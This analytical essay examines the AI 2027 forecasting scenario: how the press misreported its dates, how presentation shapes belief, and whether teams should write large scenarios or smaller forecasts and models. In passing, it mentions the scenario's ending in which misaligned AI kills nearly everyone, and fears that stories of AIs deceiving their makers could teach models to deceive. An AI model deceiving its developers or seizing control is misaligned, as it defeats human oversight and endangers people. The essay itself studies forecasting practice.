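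No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AI scenario changes the probabilities people give. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments with 10,800 participants, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. However, the experiments measured how headlines affect concern, which is different from how a full scenario affects probability estimates. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people *AI 2027* and others a table of its authors' forecasts, then asking both groups when they expect superintelligence.

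### The year in the title

*AI 2027* came with warnings about its date from the start. Scott Alexander announced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly. As far as MIRI's commentator knew, nobody involved expected events to move as fast as they do in the story.

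The scenario's own website was less clear. Its introduction called the story "our best guess", and a box partway through described the rate of AI progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The second phrase was about how fast AI would improve once the takeoff began, but a reader could easily think it was about the date. More than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added its note saying that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

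Lifland told AXRP that the title *AI 2027* contributed to readers' focus on dates more than the team had expected. Some fixed on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. The complaint is reasonable, because most people who hear of a work learn little beyond its title, and a single year can't show a distribution. Lifland still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to take seriously the possibility of superhuman AI arriving soon.

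Even readers willing to bet against *AI 2027* tended to focus on its timing. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to propose bets, and found that most of the offers were about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. One early bet, for $100 on each side, was on whether AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. In another, the researcher Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and receive $100 if it doesn't. At those odds, he should expect to profit only if he is at least 89% sure that it will be less accurate.

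### A postponed doomsday

The team's December 2025 model gave later dates than the one published with the scenario, and in January 2026 newspapers reported this as a delay to the destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Dnes.bg published a Bulgarian version, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed").

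The least accurate account came from the business magazine Inc., whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) began by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence doesn't exist until December of that year, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland set out what he thought the press had got wrong. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a date that the new model produced from median settings, which exaggerated the change. They also treated the model's default results as Kokotajlo's view, although the settings were Lifland's. Comparing each man's median for AGI with his own earlier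 one gives a smaller delay:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the press: the year in the title and the model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The press was right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo had written on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Guardian's story, as Dnes.bg translated it, also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected AI to take longer. Someone who saw only the headline would have missed the main caveat. Lifland acknowledged that the correct comparison was hard to make because the team had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

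Another error appeared when the story was repeated. The new publication was a model of AI's abilities, so it would not have included a date for human extinction. The English story noted that it contained no such date, but tportal, a Croatian site, reported that such predictions had been left out of the new version, as if they had been withdrawn.

Both forecasters had made much larger revisions in the past. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to about 2030 by that November, though the first date is inferred from a probability he gave for 2040 and the second was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 by January 2024. Sarma and colleagues, writing for policymakers, called the later revisions a healthy sign that forecasters were responding to evidence, and thought the difference between 2027 and 2030 mattered little in practice.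 But even they gave Kokotajlo's starting estimate as about 2027, although his median when the scenario came out was a year later.

### The November 2026 forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward in an April 2026 update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, Lifland and colleagues again put a year in a title, announcing that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen "in 2027 After All". In the text, they were more guarded, giving a range of probabilities and making the forecast conditional on developers not deliberately slowing down.

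Some coverage was careful. The headline of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) said that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his story, but the article kept the condition about a slowdown and warned that METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic was a subjective guess.

The METR report and the new forecast alarmed people who already worried about AI. Kokotajlo wrote that he was scared, sad and angry. Lifland worried that within 3 to 12 months humanity might no longer be in control of its future. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who found such phrases confusing, because some people use them to mean extinction and others a gradual loss of influence. Mother Jones reported that most people in the field still thought the worst dangers were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

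Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but feared that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027. He thought plans should work whether or not it came that soon. He also complained that many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been openly describing their own acceleration.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains why he moved away from an earlier post that had largely endorsed METR's findings. He had shown that a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher could account for most of the acceleration. He then calculated that, if the speed-up were that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, their median answer was 40%, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

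Tadepalli also pointed out that faster AI research is weak evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Sceptics often expect that step to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. METR had not studied that step, so its report gave sceptics little reason to change their view of superintelligence.

His post also shows how easily a summary can omit a forecast's probability. He shortened the team's forecast to "they predict superintelligence in 2027", but the team had given a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and it ranks TED-AI below superintelligence.

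### Who read *AI 2027* and what followed

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The authors gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Kokotajlo went on Hard Fork, the New York Times's technology podcast, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme. The response was at about the 90th percentile of Lifland's expectations.

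The most prominent known reader is J.D. Vance, the American vice-president. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, evidently Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI.

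Vance's answer shows that *AI 2027* reached the White House, but not that it changed any policy. He could have worried about China without reading the scenario. No government is known to have adopted a measure because of it.

Lifland says the scenario led some people to start working on AI safety, and he thinks they probably understand the danger better than if they had entered the field another way. He was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, especially given the attention it received. Readers submitted alternative scenarios, but these were less exciting than the team had hoped.

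One of the first stories readers wrote in response, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, used *AI 2027* much as its authors had intended. In the story, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project replied that each such shock was unlikely but at least one was probable, which was part of the reason its median forecast was later than its most likely year. Many news reports later missed this explanation of why 2027 wasn't the median.

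### What presentation does

*AI 2027* invents names for its main companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, to avoid singling out a real company. The names make the events easier to follow, and the experiments on imagination suggest that they also make the events seem more likely. Readers can picture OpenBrain's managers arguing over Agent-4 more easily than they can picture what is meant by "a leading developer may automate AI research."

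A panel beside the text shows figures that change as the reader scrolls. For 2026, it lists OpenBrain's annual revenue as $35 billion and AI's share of America's power capacity as 2.5%. The figures have no ranges, which adds to the impression of certainty created by the story's exact dates.

The default settings of an interactive chart can mislead people too. The December 2025 model's website opened with Lifland's settings, labeled as his. After several journalists attributed the results to Kokotajlo, the team made his settings the default, since he is better known. This fixed the attribution, but visitors who don't move the sliders still see only one person's forecast.

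The second ending was partly meant to prevent overconfidence. Lifland told AXRP that the team feared a single ending would make them look too sure of what would happen, and thought two would appeal to more people. There is some experimental support for using an alternative to reduce overconfidence. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained how an outcome could happen were less biased towards it if they also explained a plausible alternative.

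The two endings of *AI 2027* split only after AI has taken over much of AI research. Humanity survives in only one of them, but both lead to superintelligence within about a year of the same date. A reader who finishes both has therefore imagined only a fast takeoff. An ending in which progress stalled in 2027 would have done more to prevent the misreading that followed.

Other formats leave out some of the cautions. A video about the scenario had millions of views on YouTube, and people who watch it or listen to the audio version can't open the boxes where the authors discuss their uncertainty. In China the scenario spread through news articles, forums, personal blogs and videos on Bilibili, so many people there probably know it only from someone else's summary. The Croatian and Bulgarian reports kept the plot but changed what the authors claimed.

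### Analysis or advocacy?

*AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but some readers see it as a campaign. One critic, Gary Marcus, called it a "work of fiction", according to tportal. A Semafor columnist wrote that the AI safety movement had so far used fear to motivate people, and cited *AI 2027* as a clear example. He thought *AI 2040*, which promises prosperity, might have been a better sales pitch if its message had been even more optimistic.

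Kokotajlo replied to him that the goal had been careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy many people through "clumsy framing" and hoped that others with more political skill would turn the ideas into a compelling plan.

The authors did try to win attention. Besides rewriting *AI 2027*, Alexander did publicity for it, and he wrote that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. Lifland said one reason for choosing a story was to reach a wide audience, because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. The November 2026 forecast went further and called for a pause in the same post. A reader who opposes a pause might reasonably wonder whether the authors' politics had influenced their estimates.

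Wanting to persuade people doesn't make a forecast wrong, and those who believe a disaster is coming can be expected to warn others. A better test of a forecast is whether the forecasters publish results that weaken their case. The team did this in December 2025, when its new model gave later dates, which made its warnings look less urgent. It has also published corrections and critics' objections, and all of this is good evidence that it doesn't choose its dates for effect.

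This is weaker evidence about the rest of the story, because the model can move a date earlier or later, but no similar calculation determines whether the AIs turn out to be misaligned or how China's leaders behave. Readers who worry about bias have the most reason to examine those parts. *AI 2040* openly recommends a plan, so there Kokotajlo distinguishes between working out whether a plan is good and selling it.

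### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help bring about what it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation but later became the basis for the semiconductor industry's planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Predictions of rapid AI progress could likewise speed up that progress by attracting money and researchers to AI companies.

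*AI 2027* could also encourage a race between countries. In the story, China steals an American model and is soon only a few months behind, so an official might conclude that the United States should move faster and treat any pause as dangerous. Vance's worry about pausing alone is similar. But nearly everyone dies in the ending where the race continues, so the same story is also a strong argument for preventing a race. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He concluded that America must do all it could both to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

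No one knows which effect is stronger for AI scenarios. To find out, researchers would need to know what officials and companies would have done without the scenarios, and competition between the United States and China was already intense before *AI 2027* appeared. The scenario may mainly influence people who had no firm view yet, and experiments could at least show whether it moves such readers towards supporting racing or a treaty.

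A successful warning also makes a forecast look wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, and no chance if governments impose an effective pause. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of such a pause from 5% to 15%, the overall chance of SAR falls from 57% to 51%. If the pause happens, critics may mock the forecast even though it helped prevent SAR. The November forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, which avoids this problem for readers who notice the condition.

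Scenarios may also affect AI itself. Language models learn from text on the internet, and some people fear that stories about AIs deceiving their makers could teach models to behave that way. The AI Futures Project disagrees in a 2025 post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Researchers could study this effect in a laboratory, unlike an effect on politicians, by training otherwise identical models with and without such stories and comparing how they behave.

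## Choosing between a large scenario and smaller work

The AI Futures Project had not decided what to do next when it released *AI 2040* in July 2026. It wrote that it might start another big scenario, but that "these megaprojects take so much time". A team writing one long scenario has less time for forecast updates, models, surveys and short analyses, which it could publish sooner and correct more easily.

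The team had been just as unsure after its first scenario. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 announcement of *AI 2027*, said the team might do more with its tabletop exercise, which had been surprisingly popular. Within a few months, the team was spending most of its time on a second scenario instead.

### What the large scenarios cost

*AI 2027* took more than half a year, and *AI 2040* took most of the team's time for a year. If its six authors each spent 60% of a working year on it, which is a guess, the total would be about 43 person-months. That leaves out other people's work. A part-time consultant spent much of the year criticising the scenario, and staff at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, worked on it for many months.

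METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the team to move its forecast dates by about a year in November, took much less work than *AI 2040*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly six person-months. If the guess above is right, *AI 2040* took as much work as seven such investigations. The AI Futures Project could not simply have done seven of them instead, because METR needed access that Anthropic chose to give.

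A large project also delays other work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were mostly focused on the next scenario but tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. The next update was due in early July and came out in mid-August, about six weeks late. Lifland and colleagues attributed the delay to the rush to publish *AI 2040*, a post on domestic regulation, and changes to their model. The delay probably did little harm because their forecast dates had hardly moved, but a six-week delay in November would have mattered much more.

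The AI Futures Project has mostly published shorter work since July. A list of its posts shows seven more by 18 November. Two were forecast updates, and the other five covered further research on Plan A, regulation of American AI companies, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, disclosure of how companies use their computing power, and a proposal to slow AI by reallocating that power. None announced a third large scenario, though the team could have started one without saying so.

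The November forecast is a reason for this team not to start a large scenario. A year-long project begun in December 2026 would appear in December 2027, by which time the team expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to exist. This reason would not apply to a team that expects SAR in 2040.

### What the smaller forms are for

The AI Futures Project has tried many kinds of smaller work on its blog, and each does a different job:

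| Form | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast update | The quarterly revisions of dates | Shows how new evidence changes a forecast |
| Interactive model | The AI Futures Model | Lets readers change an assumption and see the new date |
| Grading post | The February 2026 review of *AI 2027* | Compares earlier predictions with events |
| Prediction survey | The yearly survey with AI Digest | Commits people to answers that someone can check |
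| Policy essay | The August 2026 proposals for regulating American companies | Suggests what a government could do soon |
| Reply to critics | A July 2025 answer to the view that AI is a "normal technology" | Finds out what the two sides disagree about |
| Short scenario | A story about a chief executive who uses AI to seize power | Follows one danger from start to finish |
| Technical forecast | A June 2026 forecast of China's progress in chip-making machines | Estimates one input that other work needs |

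Some of these works build on one another. For example, four months after replying to the "normal technology" view, the team published an article in Asterisk on what the two sides had in common.

The yearly survey lets the team compare its members with outsiders. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 forecasters for 2025, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model made the year easier to predict, and Kokotajlo came eighth of the 138 people who, like him, had answered before it. The published ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named, so they may overstate how well the team did. Lifland stayed anonymous because he decided how the questions resolved.

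Kokotajlo and Larsen both did worst on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, where they expected faster progress than occurred. This kind of result is hard to get from a scenario, because few outsiders write scenarios of their own that graders could compare with the original.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team's scenario scrutiny can also be a small piece of work. It tests whether anyone can write a believable story in which a policy succeeds. If the writer can't continue the story believably, or if something unpleasant happens along the way, the proposal has a problem.

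One of the proposals in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* can serve as an example. It is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, and one way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models instead of training new ones. Here is an invented story about a law that says only that:

1. A company stops training and sets 100,000 copies of its best model to work on designing better algorithms. Running those copies is inference, so the company obeys the law and ends the pause with better methods ready to use.
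2. Congress changes the rule to cover only inference for outside customers. The team's own proposal already refers to external inference, presumably for this reason.
3. A new firm owned by the company's investors becomes a customer, rents the 100,000 copies and continues the research.

The law now needs a definition of a customer and an agency with the power to inspect contracts. These requirements emerged after three steps of the story, and a longer story might reveal more.

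The method also checks incentives. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the method's proponents explained that a plan is judged less favorably if it works only when a major government or company acts against its own interests. The plan's author can still argue that the government or company would do so. One reader objected that President Trump often acts on ego or whim, so interests are a poor guide to what he will do. Another wanted each scenario to state who has the authority to pause development and enforce the pause. That would be a useful addition to the example above, where the story stalls until someone has the power to inspect the contracts.

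The AI Futures Project thinks the method is rare because people have little reason to use it. Testing a favourite policy may reveal problems that rivals will point out, and testing a rival's policy is a lot of work for a small advantage in debate. If so, a funder could help by paying people to test plans they did not write.

### Comparing the formats

There appears to be no controlled comparison of these formats, in which similar teams answer the same question on the same budget. The ratings below are judgements, based mainly on the AI Futures Project's experience:

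| Format | Keeps its parts consistent | Reach | Speed | Correction | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scenario | Best of all, if the authors reconcile the parts | Potentially millions | Half a year or more | Hard | Hard, because graders must choose what counts |
| Forecast update | Only within its model | Usually modest | Days to weeks | Easy, in the next update | Easy after the deadline |
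| Interactive model | Within its equations | Mostly specialists | Months to build, then fast | Easy for inputs, hard for structure | Easy for dates, hard for structure |
| Prediction survey | Poor, because each question stands alone | Modest | Weeks | Easy, in the next survey | Easy if the questions are precise |
| Policy essay | Within one proposal | Depends on who reads it | Weeks | Fairly easy | Rarely possible unless someone adopts the policy |
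| Short scenario | Good for a few linked events | Usually modest | Weeks | Fairly easy | Hard |

A large scenario shows better than any other format how different developments affect one another. Larsen gives an example in his list of further research. Tom Davidson had criticised Plan A for leaving "dry tinder". The world keeps building AI chips during the pause, and if the deal collapsed, companies could quickly use all of them to race. A version of the plan could limit the number of chips, but AI would then produce less wealth in the 2030s, so each American would receive less money and governments might find the deal harder to defend. A separate forecast of chip production would not show these effects.

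Large scenarios have also reached far more people, though short pieces can spread widely when their news is alarming. The November forecast got 209 likes on the team's blog, slightly more than the announcement of *AI 2040* (200), while the January post about the prediction survey had 30 later that month. Likes are a crude measure of reach, and people may have read *AI 2040* on its own website without liking the announcement. Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo's reaction to the November forecast and introduced him as the lead author of *AI 2027*. So the forecast owed some of its reach to the fame of *AI 2027*, and a team without a famous scenario should expect less.

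A widely read scenario may not reach the right readers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* said they had always struggled to understand who such scenarios were for, and suspected that much of this one was too strange to persuade politicians. Kokotajlo has said that his team's first priority is to be correct, its second is to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and its third is perhaps to reach particular powerful groups. A team that puts those groups ahead of a wide audience may make better use of its time with a short paper or an exercise for twenty officials.

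Smaller work is fast and easy to correct, but someone who reads every update may see a lot of noise. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* asked how much the estimates swung with each new piece of data. Between January and August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. A team can reduce this problem by publishing its past forecasts next to the new ones, as the AI Futures Project now does.

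Scenarios are harder to correct than smaller work because readers remember the first version. Readers can also confuse two scenarios by the same people. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team pointed out that the scenario had not really depicted AI propaganda by mid-2026, and directed readers to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario.

### Whether recommendations age as fast as predictions

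In *AI 2040*, full automation of AI research and superintelligence would both arrive in 2030 without a deal. Four months after the scenario came out, all of its authors who took part in the November forecast thought SAR was likely in 2027. SAR is close to the full automation of AI research, so different definitions explain little of the three-year gap.

Some of the gap existed from the start because the team had to choose one date for the story. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in late July, gave Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. So by his estimate, the story's date was already at least a year too late when it was published, and new evidence widened the gap by perhaps another year.

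Lifland and colleagues published the November update five days after METR's report. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. If all six authors had worked on nothing else, the update would have taken 30 person-days. They could work this quickly because they had already spent many months building a model. A scenario team starting from nothing could not have responded so fast in any format.

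The general recommendation stayed current longer than the date did. In November, the team still considered an international agreement the ideal, but it wanted companies across the industry to pause first. Kokotajlo had begun to change the order of steps before the dates moved. In the July interview, less than three weeks after *AI 2040* came out, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He reasoned that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

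Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, but he soon changed that estimate too. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, later introduced a podcast with him by promising to ask why.

The plan's schedule depends most on the forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. Work started in July 2026 would finish by mid-2028 at the latest, well before the story's deal in 2029. If SAR arrives in 2027, the technology may not be ready. The deal in the story also follows a presidential campaign in which both candidates face constant questions about AI. In 2027, a different president would have to decide without such a campaign beforehand.

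A recommendation can also lose its value suddenly. A plan to prevent SAR is worthless once a company has built one, whereas a wrong prediction can still be graded. Scott Alexander defends *AI 2040* with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that in a crisis governments turn to whoever has a plan ready. If the crisis comes in 2027, a flawed plan published in 2026 is more useful than a better one published in 2028. This supports publishing *AI 2040* when the team did, and it is also a reason not to spend another year on the next plan.

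### A procedure for choosing

A team can ask itself five questions before it starts:

1. Is the question about one quantity, or about how several things affect one another? A model or survey is usually enough for one quantity. A story is more useful if each event changes what people will do next.
2. Who has to act on the answer? An official with a decision to make may need two pages and a range of figures, while a public that has never thought about the subject may need a story.
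3. How soon will the inputs change? Suppose a scenario costs 36 person-months. If it stays useful for 18 months, it costs 2 person-months for each useful month. If it stays useful for only 6 months, it costs 6.
4. What else could the team do with the time? This depends on its skills. When a reader told Kokotajlo that someone with his forecasts should set up a campaign group, he replied that his skill was predicting the future and that others would do advocacy better.
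5. Could the team revise an existing scenario? It would save time and could test whether the first authors' conclusions survive a different assumption.

Two invented cases show how the answers can differ. All the figures in them are illustrations.

In the first case, an electricity regulator must decide in six months how much power to reserve for data centres in 2029. A team of three has 18 person-months. The readers are engineers who need an estimate of one quantity, and the figures for chip sales and building permits change every quarter. A scenario would take all 18 person-months and be ready only on the day of the decision, when some of its figures would be six months old. A simple model would take 4 person-months, a survey of experts would take 2, and two updates would take 1 each. That would leave 10 person-months for studying whatever the model shows to be most uncertain.

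In the second case, two governments are considering whether to inspect each other's AI data centres, and they want to know what could make such an agreement collapse within ten years. A team of six has a year (72 person-months) to study the question. The answer depends on secret projects, company profits, elections and military fears, all of which affect one another. The negotiators need to see the order in which things could go wrong. The reasons to cheat will probably change slowly, even if the expected dates of events change quickly.

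A new scenario would cost this team 48 person-months. But *AI 2040* already describes such an agreement, so the team first spends 2 on a ten-page version with its own assumptions and 3 on role-playing the negotiation. Both show the agreement failing when one side expels inspectors it accuses of spying. *AI 2040* has no detailed procedure for settling disputes, so the team writes a variant that adds one and follows its effects through the story:

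| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Ten-page version | 2 |
| Role-plays of the negotiation | 3 |
| Variant of the existing scenario | 10 |
| New supporting research | 4 |
| Three quarterly revisions | 3 |
| Total | 22 |

If *AI 2040* did not exist, the team would have good reason to write the full scenario, because separate estimates of cheating, profits and public opinion would not show how one failure leads to the next. The team should still start with the ten-page version. If that version shows that the agreement would fail in the first year, the team can tell the negotiators at once and save most of the 48 person-months.

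### A core scenario with replaceable parts

A team can also write one large story and keep the parts that change fastest separate. *AI 2040* comes with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as secret projects, verification and economics. The team's model of timelines is separate too, so the team can change its forecast without rewriting the story. The note that the AI Futures Project added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 links to its latest forecasts.

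Some organisations already work this way. According to Sarma and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report. A full second edition followed in February 2026. Without such updates, scenarios can become outdated. The Government Office for Science developed Britain's first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

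A part is replaceable only if the story works with a range of values for it. Larsen gives an example of a replaceable date from *AI 2040*, where countries become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of models, and resume training. If they weren't confident by then, they could stay paused longer. The plan requires them to agree eventually about whether they can prevent theft, but not by a particular month.

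Other numbers matter more, such as how much a cut in computing power for research would slow an intelligence explosion. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut would make it six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In *AI 2040*, a secret project might have 1.5% of existing chips, a cut of about 67-fold. If an intelligence explosion would take a year with all the chips, and each tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, the secret project would need about 26 years. If that factor were 3.5 instead of six, the project would need just under 10 years, which is too short for a plan that waits about that long. The team could add a new estimate of 5 to a supplement, but an estimate of 3.5 would require rewriting the story.

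A scenario writer could use triggers such as "six months after AI automates coding" instead of years. This helps when events depend mostly on what AI can do, but it works less well for *AI 2040*, where moving the deal to 2027 would change which president makes it and whether the monitoring technology exists.

Other people can also write some of the parts. Larsen wants a large set of competing scenarios, including versions of Plan A that change one important assumption, and his team has considered offering substantial prizes for such work. Scenario writers already draw on other projects to some extent, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it informally consulted the AI Futures Project while writing its five scenarios.

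### Drafting with AI

AI could reduce the work of producing large scenarios. Sarma and colleagues used language models to write most of the text of their 2026 review for RAND. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, and the models wrote drafts. The researchers checked the drafts and asked for changes, often over dozens of rounds. At the end, each of the four co-authors checked every reference.

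They found that the models cited papers that did not exist, gave wrong dates and quotations, confused different concepts and made sources sound more certain than they were. The models also repeated points and used terms inconsistently across sections. At least one error, about Kokotajlo's original forecast, survived the checking, though a person could have made it as easily as a model.

Sarma and colleagues say the method let a small team produce a more thorough review more quickly, but they give no figures for hours saved. A review of existing work is also easier to check than a scenario, because researchers can look up its citations but not whether China would sign a treaty in 2029. Inconsistency across sections would be especially harmful in a scenario, since readers read a long story largely to see how its parts fit together.

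Models have improved a great deal since then and could already help with the tedious parts of scenario writing. For example, the *AI 2027* team decided that moving the scenario a year later was too much work. A model could make that change in minutes and list the passages that no longer made sense, and the team could then decide what should happen in them.

The same models could quickly write many of the alternative scenarios that Larsen wants. But a hundred stories from one model may share blind spots, a risk that Sarma and colleagues watched for even though they used three models. If the United States and China reach a deal in every story, that may only reflect what the model learned from *AI 2040*.
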